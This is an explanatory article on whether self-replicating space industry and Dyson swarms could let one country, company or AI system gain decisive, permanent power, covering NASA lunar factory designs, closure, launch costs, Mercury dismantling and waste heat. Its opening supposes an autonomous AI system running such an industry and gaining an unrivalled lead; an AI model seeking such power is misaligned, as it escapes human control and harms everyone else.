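# Space expansion as a route to decisive and permanent power concentration

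## Why might expansion into space decide who holds power for good?

Some researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence see space as a possible route to permanent power. They worry about an industry of machines that would mine asteroids or moons and use the material to build solar collectors and more machines, growing with little help from Earth. The first country, company or autonomous AI system to run such an industry might gain so large a lead in energy, wealth and weapons that no rival could ever catch up. No such industry exists, and the arguments for and against this concern rest on physical limits, engineering studies, economic models, strategic theory, and the current activities of companies and governments in orbit.

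Two changes have moved the idea from science fiction into policy research. The first is that launch has become much cheaper. Putting a kilogram into space cost roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, according to *Space governance*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The other change is in AI. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) consider a possible intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid progress in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems. They think it could set off a wave of activity in space, most of it run by robots and autonomous systems.

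A self-replicating industry consists of machines that mine, refine and build more machines like themselves with little outside supply. An ordinary factory makes solar panels at a roughly steady rate, but a self-replicating industry also makes more factories, so its capacity keeps doubling for as long as materials, energy and room last. The largest thing such an industry might build is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors that orbit the Sun and together capture a sizeable part of its output. Writers on the far future use the term "cosmic endowment" for all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach, including what lies beyond the solar system.

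In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination". Stone and colleagues use nearly the same definition and add that the holder faces no effective opposition. They call this a very high bar. A country can be by far the richest and best armed in the world, as the United States was in 1946, and still not meet it.

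### How much energy is at stake

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions, and Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of them, or one part in 2.2 billion. This fraction is the area of Earth's disc, πr², divided by the area of the sphere over which sunlight has spread when it reaches Earth, 4πd², where r is Earth's radius of about 6,400 kilometres and d is its distance from the Sun of about 150 million kilometres. People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts.

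| | Watts | Multiple of present human energy use | Doublings from present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0 |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,500 | 13 |
| 0.1% of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²³ | about 20 billion | 34 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion | 44 |

A swarm that caught only a thousandth of the Sun's light would therefore take in about 2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The last column shows why people concerned about this worry about small beginnings. An economy that kept doubling would need 34 doublings to get from today's energy use to a thousandth of the Sun's output, and ten more to capture all of it. A rival one doubling behind would have half the leader's capacity, and one ten doublings behind would have about a thousandth. How long a doubling would take is much disputed.

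Turning this sunlight into wealth would take large amounts of raw material. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reasons in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that harnessing all the Sun's energy could raise economic output by a factor of a billion, provided raw materials are not a bottleneck. At Earth's distance from the Sun, collectors for a thousandth of its light would cover about 280 trillion square kilometres, roughly half a million times the Earth's surface. Collectors at a tenth of that distance would need only a hundredth of the area, but they would have to survive much more heat. At either distance, the collectors would need metal, and the machines using the power would have to shed their waste heat.

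Even so, Stone and colleagues treat it as settled that industry in space will eventually outgrow industry on Earth if industrial civilisation keeps growing. Growth on Earth runs into limits, such as the warming that waste heat would cause, and a square metre of solar collector in certain orbits receives five to seven times as much usable energy as it would on the surface. These facts don't show who will own the industry in space, or whether it will have one owner or many.

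### The argument in five links

To get from the size of the Sun to permanent rule by one actor, an argument has to pass through five claims.

1. Industry in space copies itself, from local materials, fast enough to matter.
2. A head start in that growth becomes a dominant share of the whole.
3. A dominant share of what is in space gives power over Earth.
4. The power lasts.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

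Any of these can be false while the others are true. Suppose the machines can make nearly all of their own mass but still need computer chips from Earth. Their growth is then limited by how fast rockets can deliver chips, and whoever owns the chip factories and launch sites can stop it. Or suppose the machines can copy themselves fully, but so can everyone else's. Machines that can reproduce on an asteroid can presumably reproduce in a desert too, so every government with the technology would have a strong reason to start at once, and the head start might shrink to weeks.

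Whether expansion into space would give its owner power over Earth is a separate question from the two claims about growth. A swarm of solar collectors near the Sun would produce a huge amount of energy, but far from Earth. To coerce a nuclear-armed state, the swarm's owner would need a way to turn that energy into a weapon or an economic offer that nobody could refuse, and would need to survive the state's response. Without this, the owner might be extremely rich and still unable to control the Chinese or French government. Any power the owners did gain might not be permanent, since they could lose it through a split or coup among themselves, or because rivals caught up. The expansion may also never get that far, because other governments could see it coming and bargain, sabotage it, or go to war.

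A chain of claims like this is weaker than it seems. If each of the five claims had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance; at 50% each, it would have about a 3% chance. These percentages are only illustrations, and a real estimate shouldn't treat the claims as independent, because very fast progress in AI would make self-replication more likely, increase the head start and give rivals less time to react.

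The argument also works without one of the claims. World domination in Bostrom's sense requires power over Earth, but an actor could control nearly everything else without it. An actor that held the Sun's output and left every existing state alone within its borders would still decide what happened to nearly all the resources within reach. That alone would be an extreme concentration of power over the long run. Much of the disagreement about how worried to be depends on which of these two outcomes people have in mind.

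### How the idea developed

In Bostrom's book, a project gains a decisive lead by building superintelligent AI before anyone else, and space is mostly the prize. Davidson's August 2025 essay makes space one of the means of gaining power. He looks for a route to dominance that involves no aggression and breaks no international norm. His main question is whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow everyone else, which he studies using growth models in which larger economies grow faster. His second argument is about grabbing resources that nobody yet owns, above all the Sun's energy.

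Davidson distinguishes two versions of the argument. In the modest version, countries take shares of space in proportion to the size of their economies, which raises nobody's share but makes a temporary lead last. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Without expanding into space, it would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and other countries would catch up. If it takes 90% of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, the others could later match its technology but never its resources. In the stronger version, expansion is winner-takes-all, so a country with 60% of world output ends up with more than 90% of the solar system. Davidson leaves open whether such dynamics exist. He notes that other countries might foresee the result and resist, and that the leader might credibly promise not to infringe on their sovereignty.

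Jordan Stone divides the contest into three stages, each over a larger territory. The first is for Earth, which an actor could win by controlling the most capable AI or by mastering self-replicating machines first. If nobody wins, the powers compete for the Sun, which an actor could win by building a Dyson swarm. If several powers share the Sun peacefully, they race to settle the other stars of the galaxy. Stone gives this last stage very little weight. An actor that leaves early for the nearest star, without a swarm to power its departure, travels slowly, and an actor that stays home and builds a swarm can overtake it or interfere with it. With many powers spread across many stars, there may be no single winner.

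The five claims above make up Stone's second stage, the contest for the Sun. This stage matters only if the contest on Earth ends without a winner, and that condition may not hold. Energy use on Earth could double something like 13 times before it equals the energy the planet intercepts, though waste heat would become a problem well before then. A lead that compounds over even half of those doublings might decide the contest without any expansion into space. But a power that is losing on Earth might go to space precisely because it is losing. Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss a version of that case in Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), which considers whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

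Settling the galaxy might make a concentration of power very hard to undo. An 80,000 Hours guide describes small, fast probes that could build settlements from blueprints and then replicate. People on Earth could launch many of them at once, and the launch might fix the pattern of settlement over a large part of the accessible universe. The guide quotes Holden Karnofsky, who thinks that whoever runs this process might choose who governs the settlements and what values they hold, in a way that stays stable for billions of years. 80,000 Hours considers the case very speculative.

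### How likely, and who doubts it

Stone and colleagues assign rough probabilities to three outcomes of a contest for the solar system. They give about 10% to a baseline in which space matters strategically but only mirrors the balance of power on Earth, about 85% to a serious case in which growth in space compounds into a big lead that a well-resourced follower could still close, and about 5% to a decisive strategic advantage. They therefore expect the head start to be real but most probably not permanent. These figures are judgements rather than the output of a model, and the 5% covers one mechanism, in which the first mover shoots down its rivals' rockets as they leave the ground. Stone and colleagues acknowledge other plausible ways to gain a decisive advantage through space, but give no separate probabilities for them.

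Davidson's main doubt is that followers can copy technologies the leader had to invent, and only a large, well-coordinated effort would stop them. Adam Becker objects to Silicon Valley's plans for space empires altogether, and a review of his 2025 book *More Everything Forever* in The Space Review quotes his line that Mars "would make Antarctica look like Tahiti". That is a strong argument against people living on Mars but a weak one against robots working on asteroids, since robots don't need air. In *Space Rush*, the astronomer Michael Brown thinks that present projects are not a stepping stone to a Dyson sphere at all.

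Brown was responding to the US Federal Communications Commission, which in November 2026 approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a constellation of one million satellites that would carry AI data centres. The commission claimed that the project would bring humanity closer to a "Kardashev II civilisation", one that can harness the full power of its star. Brown called this "science-fiction silliness", and the arithmetic supports him. Each satellite would be 75 metres wide. Even if each were a full square of solar collector, the million together would catch about 8 × 10¹² watts of sunlight, or about two parts in 100 trillion of what the Sun emits. That is still more than a third of the rate at which people now use energy. The approval came from one national regulator, and Universe Today's *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers* reports that Andreas Kaufer, who directs the European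 Southern Observatory, responded by calling for international mechanisms to assess such projects.

Starmind differs from the feared industry not only in size but also because its satellites would not make more satellites. Brown estimates that if each lasted five years, as SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites do, the company would have to launch about 500 a day to maintain the constellation. Factories on Earth would have to build them all.

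## Can industry in space build copies of itself?

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the middle of the twentieth century that a machine can in principle build a copy of itself, as Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) recount in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. He imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts and carrying a tape of instructions. It picks up a part, checks it against the tape, and either adds it to the new machine or throws it back. When the new machine's body is complete, the old one copies its tape into it and switches it on. Von Neumann assumed that the parts already existed, but a machine on the Moon or an asteroid would have to make them from rock, and most of the doubt about self-replicating industry concerns that step.

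### What the plant has to do

In the summer of 1980, NASA brought a team to the University of Santa Clara to study automation in space. Some of its members designed a factory on the Moon that would build more of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath edited the team's report, and Freitas and Zachary (1981) described the factory in a shorter paper. The design begins with a "seed", a first set of machines that rockets deliver from Earth.

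Mining robots resembling front loaders dig a ring-shaped pit around the plant and carry the soil to hoppers at its edge. A chemical section sorts the soil into minerals with electric fields, then treats them with hydrofluoric acid to recover metals, oxygen and other elements. The robots tip the waste back into the inner side of the pit. Paving robots can then use focused sunlight to melt the surface into basalt slabs, so that the plant spreads outward over ground it has already mined.

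In the fabrication section, a casting robot makes moulds, furnaces fill them with molten basalt, iron or aluminium, and lasers cut the castings to their final shape. Finished parts go to a warehouse. Assembly robots fit them together and inspect the result, and mobile robots carry the new machines to the edge of the plant or use the parts to repair old ones. A roof of solar cells, three or four metres above the ground, powers the plant and has to expand as the plant grows. A central computer, partly buried to protect it from radiation, schedules the work.

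All the sections have to grow at the same rate, because the slowest one limits the growth of the whole factory. The mass of the chemistry section is the least certain, with the team's estimates ranging from 15 to 76 tonnes. The solar roof weighs 22 tonnes, the paving robots 12, and the mining robots a little over 4. The whole seed factory weighs between 63 and 146 tonnes and draws between 0.5 and 11.5 megawatts.

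The team chose this study's well-known figures, a 100-tonne seed that copies itself in a year, as trial values. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, it was within the range of figures from earlier studies, and NASA's former administrator had already used it in speeches. The detailed estimates came later and were consistent with that mass.

The seed takes a year to unpack. If each plant then builds one copy of itself a year, there are 512 plants after ten years and about 131,000 after 18, which together could make 13 million tonnes of machinery a year. The team also calculated a faster case, in which all the existing plants cooperate on each new copy so that it starts work sooner, and the total multiplies by about 2.7 a year instead of 2. After 18 years, output in this case reaches 3.7 billion tonnes a year, which the team compared to the whole industrial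 output of humanity at the time. That is 280 times the output of the first case, and the only difference is the assumption about how the plants share work.

Crowding could slow growth in either case. Two participants in the study pointed out that a plant surrounded by others has nowhere to put its next copy, so only the plants at the edge can add to the total. The rest of the team answered that conveyors and internal reorganisation could keep the inner plants supplied and useful. About 3 billion seeds would cover the Moon, and yearly doubling would reach that number in a little over 30 years.

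### Why the last few per cent are hard

All these growth figures assume that the plant makes everything it needs. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that a plant can make, measured by mass or by type of part. Closure also applies to energy and information. Information is the easiest to import because it weighs nothing. People on Earth could steer robots on the Moon by radio, with a round-trip delay of about 2.5 seconds. Remote control gets harder with distance. Alex Tolley explains in an essay for the website Centauri Dreams that most asteroids are too far away for it, so machines there would have to run themselves.

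To copy itself without imported parts, a plant must make every part it contains, which is difficult because making one part can require machines with new parts of their own. Ball bearings, for example, require a grinding machine, and some of that machine's parts require further machines. If each part on the list of parts to be made adds more than one new part on average, the list never ends and the plant can never make everything it needs. If each adds fewer than one, the list is finite. A list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 if each part adds an average of half a new part, and to 10,000 if each adds nine-tenths.

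The list is certainly finite for Earth's industrial economy, which makes all its own machines. But that economy uses millions of factories and workers, and the question is how far it can shrink. Freitas and Zachary wrote that the "minimum size of a self-sufficient 'machine economy' remains unknown". Neither the 1980 study nor the later modelling settles the question.

Elements that are rare in lunar soil cause a separate problem, because a plant has to process much more soil to get them. The soil needed per kilogram of machine is the element's share of the machine, divided by its share of the soil and by the fraction that the chemistry recovers, which the NASA team set at 93%. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil in the dark lunar plains, so a machine that is one-tenth aluminium needs only about 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up about 14 parts per million, so a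 machine that is just 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms. The NASA design avoids this by making its wire from aluminium and insulating it with spun basalt.

Such substitutions greatly reduce the amount of soil a factory must process. The team calculated that a factory using only 18 elements could reach full closure by processing 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. A factory using the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s would need almost 3,000 kilograms. But in every case the team examined, the factory could exceed 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and ship the rest from Earth. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts". They include chips, bearings, precision instruments and other things that are light but hard to make.

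The figure of 90 to 96% closure often cited in discussions of lunar industry comes from earlier studies of space factories that made other goods, not copies of themselves. Those studies also show why low cost conflicts with independence. An owner who wants cheap growth would import the "vitamins", the parts that are hard to make in space, and would then depend on Earth for them.

### Starting small and growing up

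Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed getting around the problem by landing a seed that cannot copy itself (*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, 2016). The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people operate from Earth.

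This equipment builds a second generation that is worse than the first. The second generation's alloys are crude and weak, so each machine weighs two and a half times as much. Later generations improve, somewhat as industry on Earth has since the eighteenth century, except that the designs already exist. Earth keeps sending electronics until the sixth generation. The third generation makes 90% of its own electronics, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of them, including the chips.

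In the cheaper version of the plan, rockets land 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years, and the industry ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In the faster version, rockets land 41 tonnes, and the industry ends up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. Metzger and colleagues extrapolate that if the industry's energy use tripled every year after that, it would pass that of the United States in 11 years and reach about a million times that level 12 years later.

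These results come from a spreadsheet, and some depend heavily on single inputs. If the machines have sunlight for 40% of the time instead of 70%, growth falls by more than a factor of ten. Commercial 3D printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour, and at that speed one generation could need ten years to build the next. The growth cases assume 0.5 kilograms an hour, which the team admitted was high, though it expected casting to be faster. If the robots take three times as long to assemble things, the landed mass rises to about 83 tonnes unless the whole schedule is lengthened.

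The slower version of the plan levels off at about 100 tonnes before growing rapidly, and Metzger and colleagues saw this as agreement with the 1980 study. This is weak support, because the 1980 team had picked 100 tonnes as a trial value.

They also concluded that the first nation to start such an industry would have "a perpetual lead in industrial power" over any that followed. Their spreadsheet models a single industry with no rivals, so it can't support this claim. The claim does explain why self-copying industry appeals to people who think about power as well as to engineers.

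### A plant with 96% closure

Importing even a few per cent of the industry's mass from Earth requires very large shipments as the industry grows. A 100-tonne plant that can make 96% of its own mass needs 4 tonnes from Earth for its first copy, which is easy to supply. After 20 doublings, the industry weighs about 105 million tonnes and has imported 4.2 million tonnes, half of them during the last doubling.

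Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing a kilogram near the Moon's poles requires launching about four kilograms into low Earth orbit. Delivering the 96% plant would take about 168,000 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes to orbit. SpaceX, the busiest launch company, made 165 orbital launches in 2025 (Ma 2026, *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*).

| Closure by mass | Imports per tonne built | Total imports over 20 doublings (tonnes) | Flights at 100 tonnes each |
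|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 kg | 10.5 million | 419,000 |
| 96% | 40 kg | 4.2 million | 168,000 |
| 99% | 10 kg | 1 million | 42,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 kg | 105,000 | 4,200 |
| 99.999% | 10 g | 1,050 | 42 |

The table ignores wear, which would add to every row. More importantly, it leaves out the limit on how much rockets can deliver in a year. Once growth reaches that limit, the plant can no longer double at a steady pace. At 96% closure, each imported tonne supports 25 tonnes of new plant, so a fleet that could land a million tonnes a year would allow at most 25 million tonnes of growth a year, however large the plant had become. Cutting the imports per tonne by a factor of ten allows a little over three more doublings before growth reaches the same limit.

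Twenty doublings would also leave the industry much smaller than Earth's. If each 100 tonnes of plant draws 1.7 megawatts, the NASA team's nominal figure, the whole 105 million tonnes would use about 1.8 terawatts, or a tenth of the energy that people use today. To outgrow Earth's industry, it would have to keep doubling, and it would have to become almost independent of Earth well before then.

The bottom row is the best case for a plant that imports only bare chips. If these came to 10 grams per tonne, 42 flights would be enough for all 20 doublings, so shipping would hardly matter at first. Ten more doublings would raise the total to 43,000 flights, which is why Metzger and colleagues want machines for making chips on the Moon. Even at 99.999% closure, a supplier on Earth could stop the growth by refusing to sell the chips.

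### What nobody has tested

Neither team built or ran a self-replicating plant, even a small one on Earth. The NASA team recommended a simple laboratory demonstration as the next step and called its numbers "only crude estimates". It also did not list every part in the factory, down to the screws and washers, which would be necessary to show that the factory could make all its own parts.

Electronics is the weak point of the later study. The shares that each generation makes for itself, from 90% up to 100%, are targets that Metzger and colleagues fed into the model. The model therefore assumes, rather than shows, that lunar industry could make chips by its fifth generation. It allows 80 tonnes of construction equipment for building dust-free laboratories, but it doesn't track the supply of the very pure chemicals, precise optics and many specialised tools that a chip factory also needs. It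 also leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of paying people on Earth to operate the robots. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) roughly estimates part of this cost. It puts a small crewed outpost and the development of the industrial hardware together at less than 30% of the civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station.

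Engineers have tested some of the steps. Metzger's team and its partners ran excavators and oxygen plants on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, in 2008 and 2010. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper from Carleton University in Canada, starts from a 72-kilogram package designed to extract water ice and oxygen from lunar soil. Oxygen is among the easier products because it makes up about 40% of the soil by weight.

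In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a factory in which industrial robots would make other robots, with about 100 people supervising. Such a factory automates assembly and some machining, but it buys its chips and metal. Neil Gershenfeld's laboratory at MIT has designed a system of self-replicating robots small enough to fit inside a miniature satellite, according to Tolley. A machine that assembles copies of itself from ready-made modules is close to von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts, but something else still has to make the parts.

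Both designs need machines that can run a factory and find and fix faults. Metzger and colleagues expected robots to manage that on the Moon by about 2030, based on forecasts made in 2003. Better AI could provide that control directly. It could also search for designs that use fewer elements and fewer kinds of part, which would raise closure. But it can't change how much copper the Moon has, and a new design for a chip factory would still have to be built and tested.

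### How near present projects come

The largest industrial projects now planned for space are orbital data centres, satellites that carry AI chips and run them on the extra solar energy available in orbit. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack et al., May 2026) puts the break-even point with data centres on the ground at a launch price of around $100 per kilogram, if servers and cooling systems also become somewhat lighter. At $50 per kilogram, with much lighter hardware, orbit might be cheaper.

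Present prices are far from that. The consultancy BCG (2026) estimates that launching one gigawatt of computing would cost roughly $30 billion at today's price of about $1,500 per kilogram, which implies about 20,000 tonnes of hardware. Space4Peace's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal* reports that the space engineer Andrew McCalip has calculated a total cost of $42.4 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre in orbit, almost three times the cost on the ground. Any large fall in price depends on Starship, SpaceX's reusable heavy rocket. Forethought considers it the only vehicle on course to reach the necessary price and number of flights in the near term, and SpaceX hoped to finish developing it by late 2026.

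Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, predicted in February 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months. He also predicted that within five years SpaceX would launch more AI capacity every year than the total then running on Earth, which he thought would take about 10,000 launches a year. The consultancy Bain & Company thinks orbital data centres could begin to scale in the early 2030s.

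Companies have announced far more than they have flown. SpaceX plans a million Starmind satellites, the start-up Starcloud has filed plans for 80,000, and Google intends to launch prototypes in 2027. Starcloud had $34 million in funding when it filed. SpaceX has far more money, including agreements to sell computing power to Anthropic and Google that could be worth over $70 billion, although Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* notes that cancellation rights begin after December 2026. By February 2026, the three companies had flown one test satellite, which SpaceX launched in November 2025 with a Starcloud AI server on board.

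None of these satellites would copy itself, so their closure is zero. BCG names maintenance in orbit and cooling as the two main obstacles, so even the repair step of the 1980 design is missing.

SpaceX's stated plans for the Moon come closer to self-replicating industry. The company wants factories there and a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that would throw satellites into space without rockets. A mass driver suits the Moon because escaping it takes about 0.8 kilowatt-hours of energy per kilogram, roughly one twenty-second of what escaping Earth takes, and there is no air to slow the satellites down. In 1980, the NASA team listed mass drivers among the possible products of its proposed factory. But SpaceX has only announced these plans, and no factory operates on the Moon. A lunar factory that turned local metal into satellites would not be self-replicating unless it also made excavators,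 refineries and more factories.

Cheap launch could either help or hinder self-replication in space. At $1,500 per kilogram, putting the 96% plant's imports into orbit for 20 doublings would cost about $25 trillion. At $100 it would cost $1.7 trillion, and $25 trillion would pay for almost four more doublings. A plant that couldn't make all its own parts could therefore grow much larger before the cost of imports stopped it. But cheap launch could also weaken the case for making things in space. SpaceFab, a start-up, hoped to send one-tonne craft to mine iron and nickel from asteroids and make many of their own tools there. Tolley warned that cheap rockets might make it cheaper to send raw materials up from Earth than to mine them in space. Similarly, a company that can buy a part on Earth and launch it for very little has little commercial reason to learn to make it on the Moon.

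## How quickly could a Dyson swarm be built?

Much of the discussion of how long a Dyson swarm would take to build starts from a single model, in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They proposed building a swarm from the planet Mercury to supply the huge amount of energy needed to send probes to other galaxies, and calculated that machines could take the planet apart in 31 years and 85 days. They used exploratory engineering, their term for working out what known physics allows, whether or not anyone is likely to build it. They assumed that people will eventually automate every task, including building new factories, so the machines would need nothing from Earth once the work had started.

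### Taking Mercury apart

The collectors in this model are thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. If half of Mercury's mass were made into mirrors covering that sphere, they would have a mass of 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg thought this was ample, and expected the real structure to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of stiffer struts.

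The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface and then repeats a loop:

1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight that falls on them to Mercury as usable power.
2. A tenth of that power throws material off the planet, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing the material, or is lost.
3. Half of the material is suitable for collectors.
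4. The new collectors start work five years after the material leaves the ground.

A square kilometre of collector at Mercury's distance receives about 9 gigawatts and delivers 3. A tenth of that, 0.3 gigawatts, can lift about 33 kilograms a second, or a little over a million tonnes a year. Half of this is enough for about 134 square kilometres of new collector. Armstrong and Sandberg gave the loop in words and numbers, but it amounts to a short equation:

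dA/dt = 134 × A(t − 5)

A is the area of working collector in square kilometres and t is the time in years. The rate at which new collectors start working depends on how many were working five years earlier. Power at first rises in five-year steps, then settles into smooth exponential growth at a rate g, where g = 134 × e^(−5g). Solving this gives g of about 0.98 a year, or a doubling every eight and a half months.

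According to the equation, dismantling the planet takes about 36 years, somewhat longer than Armstrong and Sandberg calculated. The collector area doubles about 55 times in both calculations. Armstrong and Sandberg found that most of the planet's mass is removed in the last four years, and the equation gives a figure of 98%.

The five years are therefore a delay, though people often mistake them for a doubling time. Jordan Stone, for example, has called them "essentially the doubling time". If they were, 55 doublings would take about 275 years. The delay still matters more than anything else in the loop. Cutting it to one year reduces the mining time in the equation from 36 years to about 10, whereas doubling the collectors' efficiency saves only about four years.

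The model also leaves out the mass of the mining and refining machinery. In its last year, the machines dig up more than 60% of the planet. A plant that needed a year to copy itself, like NASA's lunar factory, would weigh about as much as it produced in that year. Industrial machinery can produce more for its weight. The stripped-down aluminium smelter in Damon Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* (2026), a study of how fast an automated economy on Earth could grow, weighs about 200 tonnes and makes 810 tonnes of metal a year. But even if smelters made four times their own weight a year, those needed for the last year of the Mercury project would weigh about 8% of the planet, and they would have to be built beforehand.

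### How much depends on the doubling time

Stone has tried changing the model to take apart asteroids instead of Mercury, place the swarm closer to the Sun, account for refining and vary the time it takes to build each collector. He concluded that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years to build. He calls this range a subjective opinion, and others cannot check it because he has not published the model. He has held it back partly because he is still working on it and partly because he worries about the effects of showing that swarms are easier to build than people thought.

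A reader replied to Stone that the lower end of the range could be much too high. A colony of 10⁹ kilograms (a million tonnes) would have to grow by 14 orders of magnitude, or about 47 doublings, to match Mercury's mass of roughly 10²³ kilograms. If it doubled every month, that would take about four years. The reader noted that this ignores constraints such as waste heat.

A million tonnes is a large starting mass, 10,000 times that of NASA's proposed 100-tonne seed. The table compares it with starting from 100 tonnes, which takes 13 more doublings.

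| Doubling time | From a million tonnes to 10²³ kg | From 100 tonnes to 10²³ kg | From 100 tonnes to a thousandth of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 233 years | 299 years | 249 years |
| One year | 47 years | 60 years | 50 years |
| One month | 3.9 years | 5 years | 4.2 years |

The build time changes by a factor of 60 from the top of a column to the bottom, while starting with 10,000 times less mass adds only about a quarter to it. The last column shows that the first thousandth of a swarm takes more than four-fifths of the time, because only ten doublings remain after that point. An industry could therefore look insignificant for decades and then finish the swarm within a few years.

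The one-year figure has the best support. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that robot factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year if AI did all the thinking. Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, reached a similar result from US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He assumed that robots and computers replaced human workers, factories ran at emergency rates and all output was reinvested. The economy could then double no faster than about every seven months with today's energy sources, or every 17 months on solar power alone. According to a summary of his work in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a doubling time of roughly a year holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. The Mercury model's eight and a half months is thus close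 to the fastest that existing industry on Earth, which already has mines, roads and suppliers, could manage with free labour.

Doubling in a month requires new technology. Binder designed a solar power system on Earth to reproduce as fast as possible, with plastic-film panels that last only a year, and estimated that it could double in ten days to a month. Forethought thinks very small robots might eventually replicate in days or weeks, partly by analogy with living things. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calls biological growth rates weak evidence, since fruit flies show only that physical things can double quickly. Binder's work was the only public analysis Epoch AI could name that starts from explicit assumptions about AI and estimates how fast a particular technology could grow.

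None of these growth rates accounts for the time needed to invent the machines. Stone thinks construction might begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mostly on when very capable AI arrives.

### Energy payback

An industry that runs on solar collectors can't grow faster than its collectors pay back the energy used to make them. Binder adds the energy needed for the factories, which matters more the faster the economy grows, because young factories have had less time to spread their own cost over many products. For a solar grid with 1,000 kilometres of transmission line and storage for the night, his equation is

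10.4g + 154g² = 1

where g is the growth rate per day. The first term is the energy that goes directly into the grid and the second is the energy in the factories. The solution is about 0.054 a day, a doubling every 13 days, and delays in the supply chain raise this to 16. Binder warns that robots and computer chips need longer supply chains and might hold growth back more than energy does.

Energy would be a weaker constraint near the Sun. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 45 times as strong as the average over day and night at a good site on Earth, and a collector in orbit needs no storage. In the Mercury model, a collector takes under three days to generate as much energy as it took to make. The energy to make it includes about 160 megajoules per kilogram of finished collector for refining and losses, compared with the 13 that Binder lists for carbon steel and the 76 for aluminium.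 Stone's complaint that the model leaves out refining is therefore only partly right, because the model includes a generous amount of energy for refining but leaves out the refineries themselves.

### Waste heat

Heat is a more serious problem for the Mercury plan. Late in construction, the swarm would send a large part of the Sun's output to one small planet, and nearly all the power that didn't lift material would turn into heat there. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay on the engineering of the plan, calculates how hot the surface would have to be to radiate this heat away. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so radiating the Sun's whole output would require about 97,000 kelvin. Rock melts at around 2,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant material the essay names melts at around 4,000.

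The need to keep machinery solid therefore limits the power, which limits how fast material can leave the planet. The table shows the resulting limits, using the essay's assumption that every joule spent on lifting produces another joule of heat. Taking the whole planet apart requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules.

| Surface temperature | Heat the planet can radiate (watts) | Time to lift all of Mercury | Time to lift 1% of it |
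|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 13,600 years | 226 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.7 × 10¹⁹ | 850 years | 14 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 168 years | 3 years |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 53 years | 11 months |

Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that only a tenth of the power went into lifting material off the planet. If the other nine tenths became heat on the planet, every time in the table would be nine times longer, though factories in orbit could do some of the processing. According to the essay, growth would stop being exponential after about two decades, and the last stages would take decades to millennia longer than 31 years.

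The last column shows that the solution is to make lighter collectors and leave most of the planet in place. A film a thousandth of a millimetre thick would weigh 1/500 as much as the half-millimetre sheet, not counting its struts. Sandberg now prefers foil collectors, which he thinks could be made from the largest asteroids alone. He considers heat a real difficulty, but a smaller one than working out how many of each kind of machine to build at each moment.

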